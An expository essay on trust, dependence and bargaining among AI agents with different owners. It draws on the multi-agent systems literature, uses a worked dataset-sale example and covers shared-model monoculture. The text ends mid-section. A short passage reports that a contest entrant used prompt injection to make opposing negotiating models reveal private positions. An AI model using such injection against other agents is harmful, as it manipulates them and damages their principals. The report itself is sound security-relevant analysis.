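# Trust, influence and dependence among AI agents that pursue their own goals

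## What changes when agents cannot be assumed to help one another

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Most agents work for a person or organisation, called the principal, such as a shopper, a company or a software project. Agents with different principals buy and sell, divide up work and exchange information, but they may not want the same things. The field of multi-agent systems, which took shape in the 1980s and drew on game theory and economics, studies how agents can manage this and what rules would help them. In the newest agents, called language-model agents, a large language model makes the decisions.

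One agent depends on another when it needs the other's action or resource to reach a goal. Dependence gives each agent a reason to influence the other, that is, to change what the other believes, wants or does through argument, offers, threats or deception. Much of what an agent does is hidden from its partner, so each needs to estimate whether the other can and will do what it expects. This estimate is trust, and an agent may decide to rely on it.

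Early researchers could mostly set aside questions of trust, influence and dependence because, as Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) pointed out in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, nearly all of them assumed that agents had identical or at least non-conflicting goals. Such agents give each other data and carry out the tasks that others ask of them, so the only open question is how they can do it efficiently. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption and rejected it as a general basis for the field. They argued that in the real world each agent has its own goals and will not necessarily help another with information or actions.

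Conflict is seldom total, and their examples rely on this rather than on an assumption that agents are generally enemies. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies may meet while on different missions, and even vehicles from opposing armies may both gain by avoiding combat for a while. An automated secretary has to schedule a meeting with someone else's secretary while representing its owner's wishes. Robots building a space station share a goal, but fuel runs low and objects drift, causing small, unplanned conflicts that the robots might also settle by negotiation.

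*Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, by Mohamed and Huhns, distinguishes two definitions of benevolence. It reports that Rosenschein and Genesereth defined it by the agents' goals, while Jennings, Wooldridge, Luck, d'Inverno and others defined it by conduct, so that a benevolent agent is one that accepts every request for help. An agent that shares my goal may still refuse my request because it sees a better way to reach the goal, and an agent with quite different goals may do whatever anyone tells it, which makes it easy to exploit. Several researchers who used the conduct definition concluded that agents that accept every request are not autonomous, and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi called universally benevolent agents "neither autonomous nor rational".

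Mohamed and Huhns reply that benevolent agents can be both. Their standard example is a mattress lying in the road. In their simulation, a driver loses 10 clock cycles by removing it and only 5 by steering around it, but removing it saves time for everyone behind. Their benevolent driver chooses to stop for the mattress unless stopping would make it late. This kind of agent is coherent, but it rests on a third definition of benevolence, helping voluntarily when the sacrifice is bearable, and so doesn't answer the objection to an agent that accepts every request. They also concede that an agent seeking the best deal on a contract will not do favours for its competitors, and any agent that bargains for a principal is in roughly that situation.

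### One designer or many

Whether the benevolent agent assumption is reasonable depends largely on who built the agents. Durfee and Rosenschein's *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes the two lines of research named in its title. In distributed problem solving, one designer, or a team with a common purpose, builds a set of agents to solve a problem. The designer sets all the agents' preferences and can make them truthful and willing to help. Multi-agent systems, in the term's original, narrow sense, have no such designer. The agents come from different sources and have their own preferences, so the most anyone can do is arrange incentives that lead each agent to choose to behave decently.

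The Contract Net, a 1980 scheme for sharing out tasks over a network, assumes that agents will help one another. An agent with a task announces it, suitable agents send bids stating how well they expect to do it, and the best bid wins. Agents take on tasks without payment and without considering whether they have a reason to help, and they bid honestly because their designer built them to. If the agents belonged to rival companies, the same rules would give them no reason to be honest, and an agent could win a task just by promising excellent work.

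Durfee and Rosenschein add that benevolence does not guarantee coordination either. In the Contract Net, an important task may go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that others could have done. Helpful agents can also duplicate each other's efforts or get in each other's way. A designer who drops the assumption of benevolence therefore still faces the old problems of timing and partial information, and must also account for the agents' motives.

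One fair objection to dropping the assumption that agents will help one another is that their builders can give them common goals, a view that Durfee (1992) attributes to some researchers in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*. This is right within one organisation, and a company that owns all its agents would be foolish to make them haggle with each other for no reason. But it does not hold between organisations, since a buyer cannot set the preferences of a seller's program. Even within a single firm, common goals only partly solve the problem. Durfee's example is a car maker whose marketing, design and manufacturing specialists all want a good and profitable car but disagree about how to get one, because each interprets the goal using different knowledge.

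### A sale between two agents

Suppose a buyer's agent needs a dataset cleaned and a seller's agent offers to do it. Careful work is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller's agent 60. Careless work is worth nothing to the buyer and costs the seller's agent 20. The usual price is 80. Careful and careless work look the same at delivery, because faults in the data show only later or on inspection.

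A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. If the seller works carefully and the buyer pays, the buyer's payoff is 100 − 80 = 20 and the seller's is 80 − 60 = 20. An agent's fallback, also called its outside option or conflict deal, is the payoff it gets if there is no agreement. Here it is 0 for both, assuming neither has another partner. Any price between 60 and 100 for careful work therefore leaves both better off than no deal. The total gain is 40, and a price of 80 divides it equally. If a second seller offered careful work at 70, the buyer's fallback would rise to 30, and the buyer would no longer pay the first seller more than 70 for the same work.

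A designer can publish and enforce the protocol of an interaction, but the agents' builders choose the strategies. The protocol is the set of public rules for who may say or do what, and what follows. In a marketplace, the rules might be that each seller submits one sealed price, the lowest price wins, and payment is due on delivery. A strategy is an agent's private way of acting under those rules, such as bidding its true cost or bidding 15 above it. The marketplace can influence strategies only indirectly, by choosing rules that make some more profitable than others.

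### The prisoner's dilemma and binding promises

Agents that each choose well for themselves can still end up with an outcome that both dislike. The standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment, and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the numbers that Rosenschein and Genesereth used in 1985, the payoffs are these, the first player's first:

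| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for the first player in both cases, and the second player can reason the same way. So both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

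Rosenschein and Genesereth change the game by letting the agents make offers. Each agent submits a move and a list of joint outcomes it is willing to accept. An outcome on both lists becomes a deal that both agents must carry out. If there are several, an arbiter picks one. If the lists have no outcome in common, each agent makes the move it chose.

The first agent can safely list its favourite outcome, in which it defects and the other cooperates. It leaves off the outcome that gives it 0, because defecting without a deal gets it at least 1. It can also leave off mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both. The other agent, reasoning in the same way, will never list an outcome that gives it 0, so the first agent's favourite will find no match. Adding mutual cooperation to the list therefore cannot leave the first agent worse off, and may raise its payoff from 1 to 3.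 The second agent comes to the same conclusion, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists, and both agents cooperate.

The proof depends on the agents being compelled to keep their promises. If they exchanged assurances and then moved freely, each would still get 5 rather than 3 by defecting on a partner that kept its word, so the assurances would give neither a reason to cooperate. Commitment removes the dilemma because it backs a promise with something that makes keeping it the better choice, or the only one. Rosenschein and Genesereth assume this backing rather than derive it, so how to bind an agent in practice remains a separate problem. Durfee mentions another solution that needs no outside enforcer. Agents that expect to meet again may refrain from cheating because the partner can punish them next time.

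Binding promises also don't settle how much each agent gets. In the 1985 paper's version of the game of chicken, two agents can agree on 3 each or on an outcome that gives one of them 5 and the other 2. An agent that expects its partner to accept 2 will offer only the outcome that gives itself 5. If both do this, their offers don't match and there is no deal to enforce. Rules for bargaining therefore have to address how agents reach agreements, since binding promises only ensure that they keep them.

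### What can go wrong in the sale

The dataset sale has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma if the buyer's agent must decide whether to pay before it can judge the work, and the seller's agent must do the work before it knows whether it will be paid.

| | Buyer pays 80 | Buyer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Seller works carefully | buyer 20, seller 20 | buyer 100, seller −60 |
| Seller works carelessly | buyer −80, seller 60 | buyer 0, seller −20 |

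The buyer is 80 better off not paying, however the seller works, and the seller is 40 better off working carelessly, whether or not the buyer pays. If both follow these incentives, the buyer ends with 0 and the seller with −20. A seller's agent that foresees this will turn down the job and keep its fallback of 0, so the gain of 40 from careful work and honest payment is lost.

The example contains at least four incentive problems. First, the seller's agent may lie about its costs, claiming that careful work costs it 75, to push up the price. Incentive-compatible bargaining rules, which make telling the truth each agent's best strategy, are meant to remove the incentive to lie. Second, the buyer cannot see how carefully the seller works, so the seller may work carelessly, a problem economists call moral hazard. Third, either side may break its promise, the buyer by keeping the money or the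 seller by keeping an advance. Fourth, a seller that knows the buyer has nowhere else to go may exploit that dependence and ask for 99, which still leaves the buyer 1 better off than with no deal.

These problems need different remedies. An inspection that exposes careless work does nothing about an overstated cost, and enforcing a contract perfectly doesn't change the agreed price of 99.

### Self-interested, hostile and faulty agents

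So far the seller's agent has been self-interested, helping others only when this serves its own goals. It is comparatively easy to deal with because it has no wish to harm the buyer. When the buyer pays, careless work earns the agent 40 more than careful work, so it will work carefully if carelessness reliably costs it more than 40. Prices, deposits and penalties are the right tools for such an agent because it responds to them.

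A hostile agent gains from others' losses or from the failure of an agreement. If a competitor of the buyer runs the seller's agent, and a spoiled dataset is worth more to the competitor than any penalty in the contract, the penalty that deterred the self-interested seller no longer works. The buyer has to limit what the agent can reach and how much damage it can do, or decline to deal with it. Hostile agents can still share some interests, however. The opposing army vehicles in the 1985 paper are enemies, but both can gain from agreeing on when not to fight.

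Other agents fail even though nothing is wrong with their goals. Suppose the seller's agent spends the full 60 on careful work, but a bug drops a column from the data. A fine may persuade the owner to buy better software, but it does not repair this delivery, and there was no dishonest intention to deter. Tests, backups and a second attempt help more.

Durfee and Rosenschein describe two older research traditions that differ on whether agents can be assumed to help one another. Researchers in distributed problem solving assumed that agents meant well and studied how they coped with different environments. In one widely used testbed, a network of sensors had to keep tracking vehicles while messages got lost and some agents broke down. Researchers in multi-agent systems asked whether a method would still work when agents were manipulative and insincere, but they usually ignored lost messages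 and delays. A buyer's agent on an open network can't assume either well-meaning partners or reliable communication. It may also have trouble telling what kind of partner it has, because a bad dataset looks much the same whether the seller was cutting costs, acting maliciously or running buggy software. A designer who assumes that sellers are cutting costs and raises the penalties may drive away honest sellers with buggy software and fail to deter a saboteur.

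### Where agents of different owners meet in 2026

Consumer shopping gets the most publicity. Retailers have spent the year opening their sites to AI assistants, and in November OpenAI introduced a Wallet that lets agents pay within limits set by a human customer (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). The sums are still small. The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, while over the same days a year earlier it handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*).

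Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to settle binding contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Agents also sell services directly to other agents. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this kind of commerce, cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in such transactions on a single platform. These transactions had no escrow (a third party holding the money until the work is done) and no check on the work.

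These encounters are most frequent in software, where coding agents open millions of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) a month. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Baltes, 2026) reports that some open-source projects have begun to restrict or shut off outside contributions. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes maintainers who use their own agents to sort incoming proposals, reproduce the reported bugs and review the fixes before a human accepts them. Some problems appear only after acceptance. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 accepted pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 by humans in the same projects, and found that the agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. Ordinary error could explain this difference, so it gives no reason to suspect a motive.

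Language-model agents do not fit the old categories well. They are not reliably rational, in the sense of choosing what yields their principal the highest payoff. Wahba reports that when Visa sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask, for example, whether the television had to work with games. The agents had no evident reason to work against the shopper, but they pursued the wrong payoffs.

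They are also not benevolent in Rosenschein and Genesereth's sense, since they act for principals whose interests conflict. But they can be benevolent in the other sense, doing what anyone asks. In a large negotiation contest run by researchers at MIT, one successful entrant used prompt injection, planting text that the opposing model takes for an instruction, to get opponents to reveal their private bargaining positions; in the same contest, PYMNTS reports, warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones. Mao and colleagues accordingly treat an agent that handles money as open to attack both through instructions hidden in what it reads and through strategic manipulation by other agents.

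How far the theory carries over depends on whether its assumptions about the other agent hold. Rosenschein and Genesereth prove that an agent can safely follow the seemingly obvious rule of never offering a deal worse than its fallback, provided that the other agent's offers are fixed in advance. They also describe a perverse opponent for which the rule fails. This opponent accepts the agent's favorite deal if the agent's list also contains a deal that is bad for the agent, and otherwise accepts nothing. In 1985 the example was a curiosity that showed the theorem's limits. A language-model agent whose answer shifts with the tone or wording of an offer is different from that opponent, but a buyer's agent that meets one cannot take the theorem's guarantee for granted.

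## Mapping who depends on whom

Before an agent bargains or decides whom to trust, it has to know which agents it needs help from and which need its help. Dependence theory, a method for working this out, grew out of Castelfranchi's 1990 work on social power, the power one agent has over another. In *Strategic Social Planning*, Miceli and Cesta (1993) define agent x as dependent on agent y for an action when the action would achieve one of x's goals and y can perform it but x cannot. The buyer's agent depends on the seller's agent in this sense because it wants a clean dataset and cannot clean data itself.

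Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, argue that when x depends on y, x will want to influence y, because x needs y's help to reach its goal. It also means that y will have the power to influence x, because y can attach conditions to that help. So the agent with more reason to influence the other is less able to do it. For example, if a seller's agent has plenty of customers, a buyer's agent that needs it can ask for help but has little to bargain with.

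Miceli and Cesta's remedy is for an agent to look for a partner that needs something it can provide. In their example, John needs someone to reset an e-mail server. Carol can do it, and she needs a translation into ancient Greek, which John knows well. John may not have to offer anything, since Carol may be about to reset the server for her own use, or resetting it may be her job. Otherwise he can propose an exchange, but this works only if Carol believes that she needs John and that resetting the server will get her the translation. The two tasks are unrelated, so John has to link them by promising to translate if she helps or threatening not to if she refuses.

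An agent can lack permission as well as ability. In *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason About Being Part of a Group*, Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi (2005) count an agent as having the power to do something only if it is both able and permitted to do it. An agent that could download the raw files by itself still depends on whoever grants access to them.

### From a list of abilities to a list of partners

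*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) turns the theory into a procedure that a program can run, called the social reasoning mechanism. It is meant for systems that agents may enter or leave at any time, where no designer can fix the partnerships in advance. Agents in these systems may refuse to help, but they do not lie, and each knows its own abilities correctly.

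The procedure starts with a record of every known agent's goals, actions, resources and plans, where a plan is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Suppose the dataset sale involves four agents, which act for the buyer, the seller, a host and an auditor. The host's agent stores the raw files, and its principal would also like them cleaned. The auditor's agent rates the quality of datasets. The seller's agent accepts data from any customer, so its plan does not involve this host.

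| Agent of the | Goal | Can do | Controls | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | clean dataset | pay | budget | release, clean, pay |
| Seller | income | clean | cleaning software | clean, pay |
| Host | clean dataset | release | raw files | release, clean, pay |
| Auditor | quality rating | inspect | test suite | release, inspect |

Sichman and Demazeau list actions and resources separately because lending something is usually less of a burden than doing a job. A colleague can lend you a dictionary and carry on working, but has to stop work to translate a word for you. But they consider only actions when they classify dependence.

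Each agent next compares its plans with its own abilities. It may find that it lacks a given goal, has the goal but no plan, can carry out a plan alone, or needs someone else for every plan. All four agents here need someone else. The buyer's agent cannot release or clean the files, the seller's cannot pay, the host's cannot clean the files or pay, and the auditor's cannot release the files.

An agent also checks that somebody in the system can perform each action it can't perform itself. Sichman and Demazeau describe a researcher who would prefer to write a paper for a prestigious conference, but nobody in the laboratory can write one section of the paper. The researcher works on a less prestigious paper instead, because even an important goal isn't worth pursuing when no available plan can achieve it.

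The agent then checks whether the agents that could help it also need its help. Dependence is one-sided if they do not, mutual if two agents need each other for the same goal, and reciprocal if they need each other for different goals. Each row of the next table shows what one agent needs from the others.

| | Buyer | Seller | Host | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer needs** | – | clean (reciprocal) | release (mutual) | nothing |
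| **Seller needs** | pay (reciprocal) | – | nothing | nothing |
| **Host needs** | pay (mutual) | clean (one-sided) | – | nothing |
| **Auditor needs** | nothing | nothing | release (one-sided) | – |

The last step is to decide whom to approach. Other things being equal, Sichman and Demazeau rank mutual dependence first, reciprocal dependence second and one-sided dependence last. The buyer's agent can offer to pay for the cleaning if the host's agent releases the files, and the host would then defeat its own goal by withholding them. With the seller's agent, one side has to act first and hope the other delivers. The auditor's agent has nothing that the host's agent needs, so it can only ask.

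An agent also prefers partners that can see the mutual or reciprocal dependence, because such partners need less persuading. To check whether another agent can see it, the agent repeats the calculation using the plans it believes the other agent has.

The table also shows exchanges that no two agents could arrange alone. The host's agent has nothing to offer the seller's agent, but it can release the files for the buyer's agent. The buyer's agent pays the seller's agent, which cleans the data that the host wants. The auditor's agent can join a similar ring if the buyer's agent adds an inspection to its plan, which it has good reason to do when faults don't show at delivery. The buyer's agent then needs the auditor's agent, which needs the host's agent, which needs the buyer's agent.

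Records can be wrong, and proposals help expose the errors. In the laboratory example, the researcher suggests a joint paper to a newcomer, believing the newcomer can use the typesetting system LaTeX. The newcomer replies that this is false, and the researcher corrects the record. The correction depends on the newcomer being honest. Sichman and Demazeau acknowledge that an agent might claim an ability it lacks in order to gain power over others. A seller's agent on an open network has that motive.

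### How alternatives change the price

With one seller, an equal split of the gain gives a price of 80. If a rival seller then offers to do the careful work for 75, the buyer's fallback rises from 0 to 100 − 75 = 25. A deal with the original seller still creates a gain of 40, but the buyer could get 25 of that elsewhere, which leaves 15 to divide. Each side gets half of that, 7.5, on top of its fallback, so the buyer ends with 32.5 and the price falls to 67.5. The rival's offer moves 12.5 from the seller to the buyer, even though the rival does no work and earns nothing.

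In general, if the work is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c, and their fallbacks are b and s, the price under an equal split is

price = c + s + (v − c − b − s) / 2.

If there is no rival seller but another customer would pay the original seller 75, s is 15 and the price rises to 87.5. If both alternatives exist, the fallbacks add up to the whole gain of 40, and 75 is the only price both sides can accept. The equal split is an assumption here, though there are reasons for it in formal bargaining theory.

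Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, distinguish OR-dependence, where an agent needs any one of several others, from AND-dependence, where it needs all of them. The buyer's agent has an OR-dependence on the two sellers, and each extra seller strengthens its position. It also has an AND-dependence, because it needs both the host's agent and some seller's agent, so either side can block the plan.

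Their measure of bargaining strength counts the partners that can do the job and need something in return. It divides each partner's contribution by one plus the number of rivals competing for that partner's help. Ignoring differences in ability, an idle seller counts as 1 and a seller with three other customers waiting counts as 1/4, so the two together count as 1.25 partners for the buyer rather than 2.

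Agents can also try to change these relations in their favour. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several ways to do this, including depriving another agent of a skill or resource, giving it a new goal it cannot reach alone, and lowering its opinion of competitors. For example, a seller's agent could deliver the data in a format that only its own software can edit, so the buyer's agent has to come back for every small correction.

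An agent that is choosy about its partners has fewer alternatives. Falcone and Sapienza, in *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies*, simulated six agents that exchanged help in arranging blocks on a table. Each agent dealt only with partners whose estimated chance of success passed its own threshold. When agents could exchange help repeatedly and a failed attempt did them almost no harm, those with a threshold of 0.25 scored 1.39 on average, against 1.27 for those with a threshold of 0.75. They did better even though only 53% of the tasks they delegated succeeded, compared with 76% for the stricter agents.

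When Falcone and Sapienza let agents exchange help only once and had them choose at random among acceptable partners, the order reversed, with the strict agents ahead 1.25 to 1.21. The difference is small, and since both rules changed at once, it is hard to tell which one mattered. The advantage of being undemanding probably doesn't carry over to the dataset sale, where a buyer that has paid 80 loses more than another attempt if the work is careless.

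### Exploiting a partner that has already invested

An agent's position can weaken between agreement and delivery. Economists call it hold-up when one side exploits the fact that its partner has already made an investment worth little to anyone else.

Suppose there is only one seller, and its agent has finished the careful work. The agents have discussed a price of 80, but nothing binds them to it. The seller can't recover the 60 it spent, and nobody else wants this dataset. If the buyer's agent reopens the negotiation, the two agents are dividing the full 100, because handing over the finished data costs nothing. An equal split gives a price of 50, so the seller loses 10 on the job. The seller's agent would have refused any price below 60 before starting, but now 50 is better than 0. If it foresees this, it will not start, and the gain of 40 is lost even though both sides would have been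 content with 80.

The buyer's agent can run into the same problem. It may agree on 67.5 while it has the rival's offer in reserve. If the rival then takes another job, the buyer's fallback drops to 0, and the seller's agent can press for 80 again. An agent should therefore work out who will depend on whom at each later stage of a deal, and settle the price while it still has alternatives. This protects the agent only if neither side can reopen the settlement.

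### Dependence in game theory

Grossi and Turrini (2011), in *Dependence in games and dependence games*, consider it a mistake to treat dependence theory and game theory as competing approaches, as researchers on multi-agent systems often have. They define dependence in game-theoretic terms, so that player i depends on player j for an outcome if j's move in that outcome is the best one for i, given everyone else's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the dependence runs in a circle when both players cooperate, because each makes the move that is best for the other, whereas players who both defect make the moves that are best for themselves.

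The buyer and seller in the dataset sale also depend on each other. The buyer needs careful work and the seller needs payment, but neither has an incentive of its own to provide what the other needs.

Grossi and Turrini call an outcome reciprocal if every player belongs to such a circle, counting a player that serves itself as a circle of one. They prove that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when the players could make it an equilibrium by exchanging control of their moves. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its move while the others keep theirs. If the buyer's agent could decide how carefully the seller works, and the seller's agent could decide whether the buyer pays, the first would choose careful work and the second would choose payment.

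Grossi and Turrini illustrate this with a puzzle about two horsemen racing for $100, which goes to the owner of the slower horse. Neither wants to move forward until a passer-by suggests they swap horses. Each then rides the other's horse as fast as possible.

The theorem identifies outcomes that agents could reach by serving each other's interests, but companies cannot swap control of their programs as easily as riders swap horses, so they need contracts or deposits to get the same effect. The definition also uses only the order of each player's preferences, so explaining why a rival's offer moves the price from 80 to 67.5 still requires payoffs and fallbacks.

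### Dependence that agents do not notice

An agent cannot act on a dependence it does not know about. Carabelea and colleagues partly build this into their definitions, under which y has power over x only if x believes that it depends on y. Falcone and Castelfranchi agree that beliefs determine whom an agent approaches and how strong its bargaining position is, but they argue that actual dependence matters too, because the facts determine whether relying on the other agent works.

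In the sale, a buyer's agent that has never heard of the rival seller will pay 80 when it could have paid 67.5. If the agent thinks the rival is still open when it has closed, it may turn down an offer of 76 and end up with no dataset. A designer therefore needs to know what each agent believes to predict its offers, and what is true to predict what will fail.

### Shared models, tools and orchestrators

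Agents can easily overlook their dependence on shared technology. Suppose the buyer's agent can choose between two sellers, but both sellers' agents run on the same company's language model. The model is a resource rather than an agent, but the company has its own goals, sets the price and can withdraw the service. The buyer's agent therefore depends on the company, even though it could replace either seller with the other.

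*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in a model's safety could affect many products at once. The index does not measure how often this has happened, because it records the features of products. They also see an advantage in the concentration, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models.

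Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A common standard should make it easier to replace one tool with another, so sharing a standard is less risky than sharing a tool. If both sellers' agents check addresses against the same online database, for example, an error in it will appear in both deliveries.

Many systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents and collects their results. The workers depend on it for instructions and often to pass on each other's output, while it can usually replace any worker whose skills are common. Its position may also give it power. In an example from Carabelea and colleagues, a football coach can decide which move a player makes because of their roles in the team, even if the player needs nothing from the coach.

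A designer can find single points of failure by adding models, tools and orchestrators to the record, then removing one entry at a time and repeating Sichman and Demazeau's check for missing actions. In the original four-agent example, the other agents can still reach their goals if the auditor's agent is removed, but removing the host's agent stops the buyer's and auditor's agents from reaching theirs.

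Shared errors are harder to detect than outages because the system keeps working. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models came from three different companies, but the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. If the errors of three equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.78, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes.

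These correlations probably overstate how much the models' own flaws have in common. The paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters that both give every event a 70% chance would therefore have identical errors on every question, although they share only uncertainty about the future. The paper also notes signs that the models had seen some of the answers in training.

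*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this criticism, that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose that two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were spread at random, they would be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. But if both always answer the easy half correctly and independently get 60% of the hard half right, the figure is 76%, even though the difficulty of the questions is the only connection between them.

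*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure is less open to this objection because difficulty can explain why both models fail better than it can explain why they make the same mistake. The study also examines how this agreement varies with a shared developer, a shared base architecture and model size.

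For the buyer's agent, the right remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If two inspecting agents miss a fault because they run on the same model, switching one to a different model may help. If the fault is hard for every current model to detect, the buyer needs another kind of check, such as a script that compares row and column counts before and after cleaning.

Shared models can also remove the alternatives that give an agent bargaining power. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a common scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall than independent, less precise judgements would. A competent seller wrongly rejected by one buyer's agent can normally try another buyer. But if all the buyers' agents screen sellers with the same model, the next one is likely to make the same mistake,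 leaving the seller without a fallback.

The usual protection is to have more than one source. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes relying on another agent as a gamble and notes that an agent that was let down could have looked for redundant sources of what it needed most. But a second source helps only against failures it does not share with the first. Nine of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index let users choose among model providers, so those users can switch if one provider raises its price or goes offline. The forecasting results give them less reason to expect a second provider's model to catch the first one's mistakes.

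## Estimating how far to trust another agent

A record of who depends on whom shows which agents could clean the buyer's data, but not which would do it carefully. The buyer's agent has to estimate how carefully each would work, in a form it can compare with the money at stake.

### Trust as a probability

Many computer models of trust start from a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) adapts it to define trust as one agent's estimate of the probability that another will perform a particular action. The first agent makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, and the action affects what the first agent should do. Both conditions hold in the dataset sale if the buyer's agent has to pay in advance.

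The definition gives a rule for prepaying. Let p be the probability that the seller works carefully. The buyer pays 80 either way and receives work worth 100 with probability p, so its expected payoff is 100p − 80. Its fallback is 0, so it should prepay only if p is at least 0.8. At 0.7 the buyer loses 10 per job on average, and at 0.9 it gains 10.

More generally, the threshold is the price plus the buyer's fallback, divided by the value of the work. At a price of 67.5, a buyer with no alternative needs a p of 0.675. If it can get guaranteed careful work elsewhere for 75, its fallback is 25 and the threshold rises to 0.925. Haggling lowers the threshold, but it helps the buyer only up to a point. Careful work costs the seller 60, so a seller that accepts 50 is either losing money or planning to be careless, and the buyer should lower its estimate of p.

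Steve Marsh's doctoral research was an early attempt to put trust into a form that programs could use. He began with probabilities but came to doubt them. In eCampusOntario's *Can We See It?*, he observes that parents who trust a babysitter don't keep leaving the cinema to check whether the probability of good behaviour has changed. He settled on a scale from −1 for distrust to +1 for trust, where 0 means that there is too little information to judge. Whether to rely on the other agent is a yes-or-no decision, and the answer is yes once the value passes what he calls the cooperation threshold.

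Marsh and Mark Dibben later coined the word "untrust" for positive values below the threshold. A seller with a p of 0.7 falls into this range. The buyer's agent thinks the seller will probably do good work but shouldn't be paid in advance, so any deal needs an inspection or a guarantee.

### Trust as beliefs about ability and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that the probability must itself be based on something. In their account, an agent trusts another when it holds certain beliefs about it, chiefly that the other is competent, intends to do the task and won't change its mind. They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of the agent's beliefs that the other has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it and will do it.

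Because the three scores are multiplied, a seller that scores 0.9 on each has an overall score of only 0.73, which is below the buyer's threshold. Multiplying them also assumes that the three beliefs are independent, which is doubtful, since a seller that knows its software is poor may also put in less effort.

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat the decision to rely on the other agent as a further step, which depends on both the degree of trust and how much risk the agent accepts. An agent may refuse a deal because the worst outcome would be intolerable, even if very unlikely. For example, a buyer whose whole budget is 80 might reasonably refuse to prepay at 0.85, although the expected payoff is positive.

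The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the concept of trust is unnecessary in commerce, because once a trader has calculated the risk, "reference to trust adds nothing". Castelfranchi and Falcone concede the point if trust is only a subjective probability. But they argue that a probability alone is no guide to which information is relevant or how to improve the odds. Their example is a father who wants to know whether a boy is safe company for his daughter. The father has a theory of what makes a person behave well, so he asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than his artistic talent or the colour of his car.

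Comparing two sellers tests Williamson's charge. The first is certainly able to do careful work but only 70% likely to bother. The second will certainly try, but its software can handle only 70% of datasets. If the buyer can only pay 80 now or walk away, Williamson is right, because both sellers offer an expected payoff of −10. The difference matters once the buyer can change the terms. A deposit would discourage the first seller from being careless but wouldn't fix the second seller's software. A trial on a sample of the data would help show whether the second seller's software can handle the job, but it would reveal little about the first seller, which could work carefully on the sample and carelessly afterwards.

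An economist could rightly reply that these are just more probabilities, such as the chance of careful work with and without a deposit. But before trying each arrangement, the buyer's agent can estimate them only if it has some idea why the seller might fail. Beliefs about ability and willingness therefore help a good deal in choosing a remedy, even though they add nothing to the arithmetic of a single decision. So a designer can have the agent record the apparent cause of each failure as well as the failure itself.

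Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that an agent may decide differently at the same overall probability of success, depending on whether it doubts the partner or the circumstances. This may well describe people, but it is less convincing for software. A program that seeks the highest payoff has no reason to treat the two doubts differently unless one kind of failure is worse than the other, for instance because an unwilling seller might also resell the raw files.

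### Learning from experience

To estimate p from a seller's past work, the buyer's agent can use the formula in Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. After r good and s bad experiences, trust is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is given the record. The formula gives the average of that curve, assuming all success rates were equally likely at the start.

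With no experience, trust is 0.5. Three successes without a failure raise it to 0.8, the buyer's threshold. After one failure, the seller needs seven successes to reach the threshold, since (7 + 1) / (7 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. Each further failure requires four more successes, because one loss of 80 cancels four gains of 20.

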